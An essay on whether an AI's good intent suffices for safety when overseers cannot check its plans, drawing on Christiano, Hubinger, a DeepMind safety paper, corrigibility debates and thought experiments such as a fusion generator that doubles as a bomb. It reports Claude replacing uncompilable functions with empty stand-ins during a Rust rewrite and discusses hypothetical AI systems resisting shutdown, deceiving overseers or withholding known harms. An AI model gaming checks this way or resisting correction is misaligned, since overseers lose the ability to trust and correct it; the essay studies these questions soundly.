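# Does good intent make an AI system safe when no one can follow its plans?

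## The question: good intent, harmful results and plans no one can check

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Under one influential definition, a system is aligned if it is trying to help, even if it lacks the knowledge or skill to succeed. Separating intent from competence causes little trouble when a person can check the system's plan and catch its mistakes. It is much less clear how much good intent helps when nobody can check the plan, as now happens in ordinary commercial uses of AI.

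*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project from May of that year. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs with over 22 million downloads a month. He had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was trying out his employer's product. The job took 11 days and added more than a million lines, which would take a person longer than 11 days to read at one line a second without stopping. Sumner read output as it came and stepped in when something looked off. But his confidence in the result came mostly from a test suite with a million assertions and from further copies of Claude, which he told to assume that the code was wrong and find out how.

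A *model* is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. An *agent* is a model that can act by running commands and editing files, then look at the results and choose its next step. The *overseer* is the person or institution that must decide whether an agent's plan may go ahead, in this case Sumner. A plan is *uncheckable* when the overseer cannot evaluate its steps or its effects with the time and tools available. Sumner could have read any single page of the new Bun, but he could not have read all of it in 11 days.

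### What "trying" covers

The definition in terms of intent comes from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, a 2018 blog post by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Christiano calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." By 2021, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, he was using the more specific name *intent alignment*.

In Christiano's own example, A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on how we read "what H wants", and philosophers of language have Latin names for the two readings. On the *de dicto* ("of what is said") reading, the phrase describes A's aim as A understands it. A is trying to do whatever H wants and has only guessed wrong about what that is, so the answer is yes. On the *de re* ("of the thing") reading,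 the phrase refers to the actual thing H wants, which is oranges, and the answer is no because A isn't trying to get oranges. Christiano means the de dicto reading, so he counts A as aligned.

On Christiano's account, an aligned assistant can make many other mistakes. It may misunderstand an instruction, fail to see that an action has a bad side effect, or see the effect but not realize that H would mind. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. It should ask H about apples and oranges when the answer matters enough to justify the interruption, but it can misjudge that too. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano says a broader definition would also be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because he thinks it isolates the urgent part of the problem.

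Christiano also concedes that the definition is very imprecise, because nobody has said exactly what it means for an AI system to try to do something. He thinks it is generally a mistake to infer what a system is trying to do from how it was trained. For example, developers commonly use *training on human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. In his view, this doesn't show that the model is trying to be helpful or trying to get high ratings. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people try to maximize it.

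The Bun rewrite is a small example of this difficulty. At one stage Sumner wanted every part of the new code to compile, meaning that the machine could turn it into a runnable program without errors. Claude replaced the functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins and began adding suspiciously long comments to explain its workarounds. Sumner thinks Claude misread the instruction, and a change to the prompt stopped the behavior within hours. He may well be right, in which case Claude made the same kind of mistake as the apple-buyer. But an agent that cared only about eliminating reported errors, and not about Bun, would have produced much the same files.

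### Outcome alignment

Most people who give an AI system a job ultimately care about the result. In an Alignment Forum discussion thread, *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, one contributor contrasts intent alignment with *outcome alignment*, where the system's causal effects match what is good, meaning that its actions bring about what people want. The contributor grants that intent alignment is the cleaner category but says that outcome alignment is closer to what we care about. The standard objection, also raised in the thread, is that outcome alignment mixes up a system's aims with its capability. The participants also disagree about whose wants are at issue. An employer might want someone to look after her parents without wanting her accountant to do it, so what a person wants an agent to do can differ from that person's goals.

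An AI system can have good intent without producing good results, and the reverse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), gives the example of an agent that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. It may have been doing its best for the grid company. Shah and colleagues class this as a mistake rather than misalignment, and expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most such cases.

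An AI can also be outcome aligned without being intent aligned. In the fruit example, suppose that A doesn't care about H but earns a commission on every orange it buys. H gets oranges and is delighted. This lasts only as long as the commission rewards A for buying what H likes, which is the usual reason for wanting intent alignment as well.

Can one get from intent to outcome by adding skill? Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, proposes roughly that. His term on the outcome side is *impact alignment*: an agent has it if it takes no actions that people would judge to be bad or dangerous. (This is somewhat weaker than outcome alignment, since an agent that sat idle would usually qualify.) He calls an agent intent aligned if the best possible policy for the objective that its behaviour reveals would be impact aligned. In other words, it would do no harm if it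 never made a mistake. That is a claim about the objective behind behaviour, where Christiano speaks of motives, but the two are near relatives. An agent is *capability robust* if it pursues its objective well even in situations unlike its training. Hubinger's claim is then:

intent alignment + capability robustness ⇒ impact alignment

A reviewer of the post was not convinced, and gave the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who is unwittingly building a powerful unaligned AI. In what sense is he not capable? One can reply that failing to see the danger is a failure of capability. This preserves the formula, but it makes "capable" mean something like "makes no mistake that matters". An overseer who wanted to rely on the formula would first have to establish that the system is capable in this sense. For a plan no one can check, that looks about as hard as checking the plan.

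### Three gaps between good intent and good results

The overseer may be missing at least three different things, and a finding of good intent helps to a different degree with each.

In a **strategy gap**, the overseer cannot tell how the plan is supposed to work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes a pure case from the design of gravitational-wave detectors. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, gave design software the components of a detector and let it combine them freely. Adhikari said the first designs were "really not comprehensible by people". Even after his team found a way to clean them up, they took months to work out why one was so effective. The software had added a three-kilometre ring where light circulates before reaching the detector, probably using a principle that Russian physicists had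 identified decades earlier but no one had pursued experimentally. Adhikari estimates that the idea would have made the existing detector 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive.

It would be a stretch to say this design software had intentions of any kind. But the case shows that a plan can be sound even when its overseers, who are among the world's best experts on the subject, find it ridiculous. It also shows that people can sometimes check a plan without understanding it. When related software produced an unrecognizable design for a quantum-optics experiment, the physicist Mario Krenn was convinced it was wrong. His team confirmed the design with a separate mathematical analysis, and a group in China later built it and found that it worked. Sumner's tests played a similar role for Bun. In both cases, people had something to test against and could test before anything serious happened, and the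 checks depended on this.

Physicists can take months to study a design on paper, but people overseeing AI agents mostly can't. Adevărul's *Agenții de inteligență artificială nu mai așteaptă instrucțiuni* cites the Wharton School's Ethan Mollick as saying that OpenAI's agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages, more than eight a second, in the 88 hours they took to reach a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Davenport (2026), in *It’s the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the size of such a group at around 10,000 agents and argues that people lose track somewhere near ten. His figure of ten is a guess, but the conclusion holds unless it is wrong by a very large factor. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap in capability widens, "especially at machine scale and speed". For sufficiently powerful systems, they do not plan to rely on human overseers alone and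 want AI systems to help.

If an overseer can't follow a plan, one worry is that the system has deliberately hidden something harmful in it. A reliable finding that the system means well removes that worry.

**The side-effect gap.** A *side effect* is a result of a plan that is neither its goal nor a means to its goal. An overseer can miss one even when every step of the plan is easy to understand. About two minutes after Sumner started his agents on all 1,448 source files, one of them ran a command that sets aside unfinished changes. Another ran the command that restores them, and then an agent ran one that discards unfinished work. Any programmer would recognize all three commands, but the agents were sharing a copy of the code, so each was disturbing the others' work. Sumner hadn't foreseen this, but he noticed quickly and banned the commands.

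He could notice because the damage was immediate and on his own machine. A side effect that turns up months later, or in somebody else's business, is harder for an overseer to notice. If the system foresees the effect and knows that H would hate it, good intent gives it a reason to avoid the effect or at least raise it with H. If it foresees the effect but thinks that H won't mind, good intent gives it no reason to do either.

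**The belief gap.** Every plan depends on the system's beliefs about what its actions will cause. These beliefs may be false, or they may be true but impossible for anyone to confirm. One of the bugs that the reviewing copies of Claude caught in the Bun code came from a false belief. The code passed a block of memory to another program to shut something down, and was written as if that program would finish with the block immediately. The program actually finishes later, after Rust has freed the memory. The code compiled and looked plausible. Sumner had set up the review so that the reviewer saw only the proposed change and none of the reasoning behind it.

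AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is at the other end. Shah and colleagues say it has an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. Suppose an agent with knowledge like that proposed a drug and sincerely believed it was safe. The overseer could learn from the agent's sincerity that it holds this belief, but she would need another way to find out whether the belief is true. Getting a system to report everything it knows is a separate problem, the problem of *latent knowledge*.

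People who agree on the facts of a case can still classify it differently. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as *knowingly* causing harm against the developer's intent, and they extend "knowingly" to cover a model that training has taught to honestly believe a harmful action is good. Christiano's definition seems to count at least some of those models as aligned, provided they were trying to do what H wants and were wrong about what that was. So "the system is aligned" can be a weaker or stronger assurance depending on which definition the speaker uses.

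### Why a reading of goals needs a price

Besides a model's actions, an overseer has two sources of evidence about what the model is trying to do. The first is the *chain of thought*, text that many models write to work through a problem before they answer or act. It is easy to read, but it may leave out or misdescribe what drives the model's behaviour. The second is the model's internal computation, from which *interpretability* research tries to read the model's goals, beliefs or reasoning.

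An AI system's goals look easier to read than its knowledge. "Do what the operator wants" is a short goal, whereas what AlphaFold has learned about proteins would not fit into any report a person could read. Researchers might therefore learn to tell whether a system is trying to help or to deceive long before they can unpack all it knows about the consequences of a plan, although a model's goals may turn out to be as tangled as its knowledge. Even a flawless reading of a system's goals would not guarantee a good result. In the fruit example, it would correctly show that the apple-buyer is trying to do what H wants, even though H ends up without oranges.

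In his conversation with Filan, Christiano described a bad future in which people understand less and less of what is going on. He compared them to a very rich person who gives subordinates instructions that never lead to anything, and who can never work out what is actually happening. He was thinking of AI systems whose goals differ from people's. But a rich person with loyal subordinates would see almost the same thing if the business were too complicated for them to explain. Interpretability might one day help him tell whether his subordinates are loyal, but he would still have to decide whether to approve plans he could not follow.

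If he signs because the subordinates are loyal, he is using an *intent-based criterion*, a rule that accepts or rejects a system or plan based on what the system is trying to do. If he insists on knowing what the papers will lead to, he is using a *consequence-based criterion*, which accepts or rejects a plan based on its expected results. An intent-based criterion may be the only one he can apply to a plan he cannot check. This is a reason to find out how well the criterion works, but it is not evidence that it works well.

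Several very different kinds of evidence bear on this question. One coherent thought experiment is enough to show that a well-meaning system could cause a terrible result, but no number of them can show how often that happens. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for centuries about people who foresee a harm without aiming at it. Their distinctions are sharper than any AI research has produced on its own, though someone still has to argue that they apply to machines. Formal definitions make words like "intend" exact enough to use in proofs, which hold only for systems that fit the assumptions. Experiments can measure how often current models do harm without apparent ill intent, and how well people judge plans they can't follow, but only in situations the experimenters set up. The incidents of 2026 involved real systems and real victims, but investigators had to work out afterwards what the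 agents had been trying to do, using whatever records the agents left.

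## The argument that a system trying to help is safe enough

Christiano claims that getting an AI system to try to help is the urgent part of the problem, and that a system that tries will help people with much of the rest. He does not claim that such a system would be harmless. Everitt (2018) goes further. He considers AI systems that would outperform people at most cognitive tasks, and holds that their greater intelligence is not a threat as long as they only strive to help people achieve their own goals.

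At its strongest, the argument has six premises:

1. A system that is trying to do what its operator wants will try to find out what that is, and will ask when the answer matters enough.
2. Operators want to stay informed, and to be able to correct the system or switch it off. A system that is trying to do what they want will let them.
3. It is easy to work out that people want this, and a smarter system is less likely to get it wrong.
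4. A system that has its operator's wishes roughly right will try to get them more exactly right, and will build successors that do the same.
5. A system that foresees more than its overseer is better placed to find the harm in its own plan. If it means well, it will drop the plan or report the harm.
6. What remains is ordinary error, which calls for different techniques and is less urgent.

If all six hold, a system that is trying to help is safe enough, or nearly so.

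Christiano asserts the premise about asking in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, and the three after it in *Corrigibility* (2017), a blog post he warns is "rambling". The premise about foresight is a reconstruction. Christiano says that a smarter system will predict its overseer better, but that is different from predicting what a plan will do. The last premise overstates his view a little. He wrote that a broader definition of alignment would include many problems that are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques, so some of the added problems could still be urgent.

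Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper on technical safety, gave a reason in the comments for treating honest error as less urgent. He wrote that a system trying to do what people want could make mistakes, but seems much less likely to cause human extinction. He contrasted this with writing down exactly what people want and building a machine to maximize it, where even a slight error in the definition could lead to a very bad result. Slightly worse motivation, by comparison, might make little difference. Shah also pointed out that people already manage to be well motivated. He could easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who knew how to derive the best possible behavior for his goals.

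### Why a helper would let people correct it

AI researchers often call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Christiano uses the word more broadly, for a system that also helps people find out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed about its behavior, and leaves them in effective control of their resources.

Many researchers expect a powerful system to resist people's attempts to change its goal, whatever that goal is, because a changed system would almost always be less likely to pursue it. Christiano proposes building a system that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference that the off button work. When she presses the button, the system turns off because she wants it to. It doesn't have to share her views about anything else.

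Christiano also thinks this preference is easy to learn. A system doesn't need a very accurate model of a person to predict that she wants the button to work and doesn't want to be lied to. Given a description of a proposed action, judging whether it would mislead her should be easier than coming up with a good deception. He expects researchers to get plenty of evidence about this long before any system is superintelligent.

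But the argument doesn't cover every kind of good intent. Suppose a system shares its overseer's long-term goals and lets her correct it only because her corrections usually serve those goals. Christiano says even a slight difference in values would then make them adversaries. If the system became convinced that she was about to switch it off by mistake, the goals they supposedly share would give it a reason to stop her. Such a system might pass any reasonable test of benevolence and still be very hard to correct. So an overseer who learns that a system means well should also want to know whether it would still defer to her when it disagreed.

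If a system does defer to its overseer, Christiano thinks it needs only a rough idea of what she wants. It can still tell that she would like that idea to be more accurate, so it will help her improve it. If it designs a successor, it will try to give the successor her preferences and not its own distorted copy. He calls this a *basin of attraction* because systems should move towards acceptable behavior from a wide range of starting points.

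One reader of this argument imagined a space probe that receives new software by radio. Engineers can switch it between many programming languages, but if they accidentally upload software that doesn't work, the probe can no longer receive a fix. Christiano similarly grants that some small changes would undoubtedly push a system out of the basin, and says developers have to design systems so that those changes are unlikely. He also grants that learned corrigibility can fail in the ways learned behavior generally does, such as by not carrying over to unfamiliar situations.

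Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is intelligent enough to reconsider what corrigibility means. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule that the system consults and could reinterpret. In 2017 neither of them had a system to test this on.

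### Harm that the overseer cannot see

Even if Christiano is right that the overseer can correct the system, she still has to notice that something needs correcting. If she cannot check the plan, she may depend on the system to report its mistakes, and even a well-intentioned system can't report a mistake it hasn't detected.

The premise about foresight is more promising where the system does predict the harm, but a lot then depends on what the system takes "what H wants" to mean. Christiano discusses an *approval-directed* agent, which represents human preferences by people's answers to questions of the form "how happy would you be if I did *a*?" Suppose this agent has designed a drug and predicts a side effect that will appear in ten years, which its overseer knows nothing about. The agent will expect her to be delighted by the drug's release if it predicts what she would say today, but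 to object if it predicts what she would say after hearing everything relevant.

The best defense of the premise is that the overseer would also object today to an agent that kept a side effect from her. The wish to avoid nasty surprises is general, and a system can learn it without knowing much else about her. But a large plan has far more effects than anyone could read about, so the agent has to choose which to report. To choose well, it needs to know which effects she would mind, and that takes much of the detailed knowledge of her values that a correctable system was supposed not to need.

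In the discussion under his 2018 post, Christiano said that by "want" he means "some hard-to-define idealization", so he would presumably have the agent predict what an informed user would say. This covers more harms but gives the agent more room for error. A reviewer of the post asked about a system that learns people's goals by watching them. If its assumptions about human behavior are bad enough, it might infer goals unrelated to the real ones, and the reviewer could not see where to draw the line between trying to do what people want and pursuing something else. Shah thought that a catastrophic plan with good intentions behind it was possible in theory but would be quite surprising from a system trained to be corrigible. He said it would be hard to call a system intent aligned if it could predict that the user would say no to an irreversible action and took the action anyway.

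That seems right for irreversible actions that the user would recognize and refuse. It doesn't help when she would approve an action because neither she nor the system can see what is wrong with it.

### Help that changes what people want

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, raised a different problem in the comments on *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. He argued that the help itself might damage the overseer's judgment. People can deliberately search for *adversarial examples*, inputs that make an image-recognition model give wildly wrong answers. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to lack similar weak spots, and even an AI that was only trying to work out how to make the world better for people could, in effect, be searching for them. An aligned AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or offer them pleasures that are addictive in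 the way video games are, but stronger. It might also, while sincerely trying to help, produce moral arguments that are extremely persuasive and wrong.

The obvious safeguard is for the system to ask people before it acts. Shah suggested that a well-motivated system would hold off from irreversible, high-impact actions until people understood their values better, much as an employee knows which decisions need the manager's approval. Dai raised two objections. First, whether an action has a high impact depends partly on what people value, which the system doesn't yet know. Second, he asked Shah to think of a human being as a badly designed AI, full of security holes, that behaves sensibly only on a narrow range of inputs. On this view, a much more powerful system can't safely ask people just any question, because the question is itself an input and might do the damage.

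Shah responded that the system should take on new kinds of action gradually, and that people should refuse anything that seemed momentous until they had thought about it for a long time. That is sensible advice for an overseer who can wait. Dai worried that cautious systems would lose out to systems whose operators were less careful, and Shah agreed that this would make the problem harder.

Christiano accepted that Dai had described a real problem, but thought it was separate from alignment and should have its own name. He put alignment first for a reason he called "entirely quantitative and very empirically contingent." He saw more than a one-in-three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 years of subjective time, and guessed that misalignment would destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value in those cases. Multiplying the two and dividing by the 20 years gives a loss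 of about 0.3 per cent a year. Working on how people's values change seemed to him maybe ten times less cost-effective. He later explained that the factor of ten referred to how much good the work would do, not how much value was at stake.

Dai thought the two dangers were comparable, and put the probability of each above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrived within the same period. He said he didn't know how to argue the point, and both men were giving rough personal estimates. Christiano had second thoughts about using a definition to suggest which problems matter most. He first said that he shouldn't have written the sentence about urgency, then decided that it basically reflected what he meant. But he added that his definition picks out one high-priority problem and doesn't cover all of them, which is well short of saying that good intent is enough.

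Three years later, in his interview with Filan, Christiano estimated that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. He then raised a danger much like Dai's. If a world with AI and a world without it came to different views about what is good, he said, he wouldn't know which was right, and he found both possibilities scary. People might not get a second try, because a society that has gone down a bad path is by then happy with where it is. For the same reason, an overseer who approves of a plan in hindsight may do so only because the plan changed her mind.

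### Intent alignment and impact alignment

Hubinger's term *impact alignment* is useful here because it depends on whether we judge a system's actions to be bad, whatever its motives. A system that sincerely talks people into a terrible moral mistake is not impact aligned, as long as "we" means people it hasn't yet persuaded.

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger says that intent alignment leads to impact alignment only if the model is also capability robust. He splits intent alignment into two requirements. The training objective must measure what people care about, and the trained model must end up with an objective that fits it, even in situations unlike its training. He counts deception as a failure of intent, since a deceptive model is trying to do the wrong thing.

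Hubinger also identifies a system's objective differently from Christiano. He suggests, as an idealization, observing unlimited amounts of the system's behavior and inferring the goal that best explains it. If the assistant who buys apples for H switches to oranges as soon as H complains, we can infer that it was trying to please H all along. But if it has a mistaken belief that no evidence ever shifts, it will go on buying apples forever, and from the outside it will look just like a system that wants H to have apples. Christiano would still call it aligned if its motive was to do what H wants, but Hubinger's procedure might well conclude that its objective was apples. Overseers have the same difficulty with plans they can't check, because the evidence that would distinguish a bad goal from a stubborn false belief may never turn up.

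### Fewer mistakes, larger mistakes

Does the remaining error shrink as systems become more capable? The harm one should expect from honest mistakes is roughly

number of decisions × chance of a mistake per decision × damage per mistake

Greater capability should make mistakes less frequent, but it also tends to increase the number of decisions a system makes and the damage each mistake does. If a better system makes mistakes half as often, but people give it ten times as many decisions, it will make five times as many mistakes. Each one may also do more damage if the system acts faster than anyone can respond, or if thousands of copies share the same false belief.

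How much the middle term falls depends on the kind of mistake. A system can learn that H prefers oranges because H will tell it. It gets much less help with an effect that appears decades later, or with a moral argument that has already convinced the only people who could correct the system. Capability has opposing effects in Christiano's example of an aligned AI that unintentionally builds an unaligned one. A more capable system should be better at telling whether its successor is safe, but an incapable system couldn't have built a dangerous successor.

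In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Joe Carlsmith discusses a related argument by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behavior in training but would lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith takes the concern seriously but worries about it less than they do, especially for systems of intermediate capability. He regards those systems as the most direct responsibility of the people now working on alignment, partly because such systems could help make later AI safe. If honest mistakes are also less of a worry in intermediate systems, good intent could do much to make those systems safe, even if it would not be enough for much more powerful ones.

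Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, draw the more radical conclusion that corrigibility should be an AI system's only goal. They argue that AI systems will by default move towards escaping human control as they become more capable, and that existing approaches struggle with the complexity of human values. Max Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that earlier researchers had tended to treat corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal, such as making the world good, and that that goal gave the system a reason to resist shutdown. In practice, developers would reward a model for behavior such as being willing to shut itself down or give up power.

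Harms agrees with Christiano that a nearly corrigible system would probably help people make it more corrigible, but he doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge automatically from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. His proposal also relies less on the system's good intentions than Everitt's claim does. A purely corrigible system has no aim of its own to make the world better, so its overseer has to judge which results are good. She would be better able to stop a plan, but not necessarily to understand it. Harms also acknowledges that essentially no empirical work has followed from the theory. Nobody has built a benchmark for it or trained a model to test it.

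## Thought experiments in which the plan does the harm

Christiano's case for good intent relies on a system that volunteers what its operator would want to know. In 2020 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described what might happen with a system that only answers the questions people ask it. His scenario is one of several thought experiments in which an AI system does terrible damage, or gives people the means to do it, without wanting to hurt anyone. None of these is a pure case of good intent, and a lot depends on what each system is trying to do.

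### A generator that is also a bomb

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth imagines asking GPT-N, a hypothetical successor to the language model GPT-3, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage to power his house. He builds the generator, finds that it works and shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb, though GPT-N would have answered that they could. People will eventually work out how, and then anyone will be able to build a thermonuclear warhead in a garage.

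Some people propose making AI safer by restricting it to actions that people can undo. Wentworth replies that nobody can take back published information, and that an AI that can't share information can do very little. He also thinks people are bad at spotting the dangers themselves. They don't fully understand what they want and can't work out all the consequences of a large change, so they won't know which questions to ask. A table saw is safe if its user is careful, which is usually good enough because anyone can see what the blade might do. But people want powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, where the dangers are hardest to see. Wentworth would prefer something like the saws that stop when the blade touches skin. The designers of such a saw have to think of the danger once, so that its users don't have to think of it every time they cut.

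One commenter objected that nothing is guaranteed never to do harm, and that nobody gives a knife to a baby. The commenter wanted a reason to think that the risk, measured as the probability of harm times the damage, was high.

Wentworth answered with a story about an airplane, possibly the B-52, that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, right next to each other. Pilots who were coming in to land kept retracting their wheels by accident, until someone put a little rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. He thinks a system that leaves safety to its users rolls the dice every time someone uses it, so some of the rolls will come out badly. If each use carries the same chance *p* of disaster, the chance of getting through *n* uses without one is

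(1 − *p*)ⁿ

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

The commenter found this much clearer but still too strong, because accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learn how accidents happen, and they could keep falling towards zero. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent in the first year and stays there, the chance of getting through a century is about 37 per cent, and it keeps shrinking over longer periods. If the yearly risk instead falls by a tenth every year, the chance of never having a disaster is about 90 per cent. The two of them mainly disagree about whether people will learn faster than the systems become more dangerous. The historical record supports the commenter, but it includes only accidents that left survivors who could learn from them.

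Someone else pointed out that the airplane's levers were adjacent as well as identical, and wondered how close an AI's dangerous uses are to its ordinary ones. A reply described a worse cockpit, with more switch combinations than anyone can test. People have found and written down a combination that extends the flaps, but it also retracts the landing gear if some other switch is in the wrong position and it is between 4 and 5 p.m. on a Thursday.

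It isn't obvious that GPT-N means well. It could have said that the design makes a bomb, but it kept quiet because nobody asked. An assistant trying to do what Wentworth wanted would have mentioned the bomb, since almost anyone would want to know. (The SmartVault, a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond, also concerns the gap between what a system knows and what it reports.) As it stands, the scenario is a good argument against relying on a system that merely isn't hostile. To challenge intent alignment, one has to change the scenario. Suppose GPT-N is instead a devoted assistant that was concentrating on generators and never considered bombs. It reports everything it knows that might matter, and the world still ends up just as dangerous.

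Wentworth would probably accept the change. In a later discussion, he more or less agreed that the story could leave out the AI and have a person spend years inventing the generator unaided. He wants a system's ability to notice subtle problems to grow along with its ability to build things. The researcher he was talking to thought that inventors could catch many unintended consequences by training themselves to imagine them and by bringing in critics to look for them. This wouldn't catch everything, but neither would an AI, because no AI will ever be omniscient.

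Another commenter described how a language model could also do worse than its knowledge would allow. Suppose 99 per cent of the people able to invent the generator would see the danger and keep quiet, and the other 1 per cent would miss it and write an article. A model that has learned to imitate published writing will then write like the careless 1 per cent, because only they published anything.

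### Misuse and informed consent

One reader said that the scenario is about misuse. The AI did what its user asked, so people could still build warheads in their garages even if the alignment problem were completely solved. The remedy would be to control who can use the model and what it can do for them, which includes not publishing the model for anyone to download and modify.

Controls like these would stop a terrorist from asking the model for a warhead. They would do less to prevent harm from Wentworth, who has no bad intentions and might well be an approved user. A small committee of careful people could ask for a generator to help the world, forget to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb, and release the design. The committee could make the same kind of mistake if it asked the AI how to align later AI systems, as some commenters suggested, because it would still need to know which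 questions to ask about the answer.

In Wentworth's example, somebody has to misuse the generator to get a warhead. But one commenter mentions generators that leak radiation, or blow up if the materials aren't pure enough, without anyone misusing them. The objection about misuse seems right for the bomb but mostly irrelevant to an overseer, who has to worry about both kinds of harm.

Another commenter proposed *consent-based helpfulness*, in which the system must be confident that the user both wants something and understands what it would lead to. Before handing over the generator, it would keep talking to the user until it was clear that he understood and approved of the consequences for society. The commenter had three worries about the more obvious approach, in which the system learns the user's values and infers that he wouldn't want backyard fusion if it endangered the world. The system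 might find plans that score well on its approximation of his values but badly on his real values, become so sure of the approximation that it stopped accepting correction, or manipulate him.

Consent-based helpfulness would have protected Wentworth, because the warning "this can be turned into a bomb" is short and easy to understand. It wouldn't help if a devoted assistant had never thought of bombs. It is also hard to apply to an uncheckable plan, because the user can't fully grasp the consequences however long the conversation lasts. The system would have to decide which consequences matter enough to explain and how well the user must understand them. A high standard would make it refuse most of the work that people want a powerful AI for, while a low one would let users consent without really understanding the plan, as patients do when they sign forms they haven't really read.

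### Is a powerful plan dangerous whoever writes it?

In Wentworth's scenario, one particular design has a hidden danger. A more general claim is that any plan powerful enough to change the world is dangerous, no matter who or what wrote it. If so, an overseer doesn't learn much by finding out that the author meant well.

Yudkowsky has taken a similar but narrower position. In 2021 he debated this with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who suggested building systems that state plans for people to consider but don't carry them out. Shah summarized the debate for his newsletter and sent Yudkowsky a draft. According to the draft, Yudkowsky replied that this might be an improvement, but not a big one, because "It is the plan itself that is risky." If the system made the plan for a goal that people didn't intend, and people don't understand the plan, it can still cause extinction. Shah wrote that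 the danger comes from the misaligned optimization that produced the plan, even if no "agent" specifically wanted the goal.

Yudkowsky rejected some of this. He denied that unexecuted plans would be a significant improvement if people were meant to use them for something powerful enough to save the world. If the plans were too weak to do any harm, the AI would be about as useful as a rock. He also thought the idea that no agent wanted the goal was confused, and said he would never put his own view that way. He didn't object to the description of the plan as risky, but it described a plan made for the wrong goal. In his comments on the debate, Shah wrote that this kind of reasoning is frightening only to the extent that it is aimed at a bad goal.

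The 2021 exchange therefore doesn't show that a planner with the right goal would come up with a deadly plan. Wentworth comes closer to claiming this in a conversation that Raemon (2022), a writer on the forum LessWrong, reconstructed in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Wentworth says that if all possible plans for curing cancer were ranked by how likely they are to work, most of those near the top would involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. He adds that most ways of acquiring them are unfriendly to human values. He explains this in terms of *bits*, the yes-or-no choices needed to specify something. Specifying "look ahead and pick whatever gets you to the goal" takes relatively few bits, while specifying what people value takes a great many. On a crude reading, a plan picked at random meets a condition of *k* bits about once in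 2*ᵏ* tries, which for only 20 bits is about once in a million.

So far Wentworth has only described the list of plans, and nobody has chosen or acted on one. He thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people wrongly locate it in the AI that makes the decisions. Raemon considers the obvious response, which is to read the plans and throw away the unfriendly ones. He objects that the reader may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly and, even if she can, may have to read an enormous number of them before she finds a good one. Training the system to produce only reasonable-looking plans might not help either, since some of those could still be bad.

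The list ranks plans by whether they cure cancer. A planner that was trying to do what people want would rank them differently, and would put plans that involve seizing a country near the bottom. But it could still misjudge some plans. Suppose that for every harmless plan that works there are 999 harmful ones, and that the planner correctly spots the harm in 99 per cent of those. About ten harmful plans would still get through for each harmless one, so the planner would usually recommend a harmful one despite its good intent.

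Those numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the 999. A planner also doesn't have to choose from every plan that might work. A doctor looking for a cancer treatment starts with molecules, so she never has to rule out plans that involve conquest. If a powerful AI searches more like she does, a far smaller share of the plans it considers will be harmful than on Wentworth's list. Wentworth's argument gives some reason to worry about a planner that searches very widely for anything that works, but it doesn't show how widely a capable planner has to search.

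### When the plan is to run another mind

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, raised a different objection in a comment on Raemon's post. He pointed out that a plan for anything complicated is usually too big to write down in advance. An AI can't tell you at the start of a chess game which moves to play, because the game could go too many ways. The problem is worse in biology, where a complete plan would have to say what to do after every possible experimental result, including results that would make a scientist rethink the whole subject. A plan that says "do some experiments and think about what you find" is much shorter, but then someone or something has to do the thinking.

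Soares concludes that if you ask an AI for a plan to do something really hard, you can get one of four things:

- a report that it found no plan;
- a report that it ran out of memory and time;
- a plan that involves running some reasoning system as events unfold;
- a request to keep feeding it observations, so that it can recommend one action at a time, by default for reasons you can't follow.

The first two cases are useless. In the other two, he says, you have to align whatever does the reasoning. He allows that cancer might be an exception, since a vast amount of fast trial and error could conceivably be enough.

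The comments then turned to whether a book written by God would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the world chess champion at the time. One participant was very confident that Carlsen would still win, because the beginner would be slower and make more blunders. Another was less sure, because half a page of moves would be enough if God could predict Carlsen perfectly. More generally, a plan can be short if the world is predictable enough, and a short plan is easier to check.

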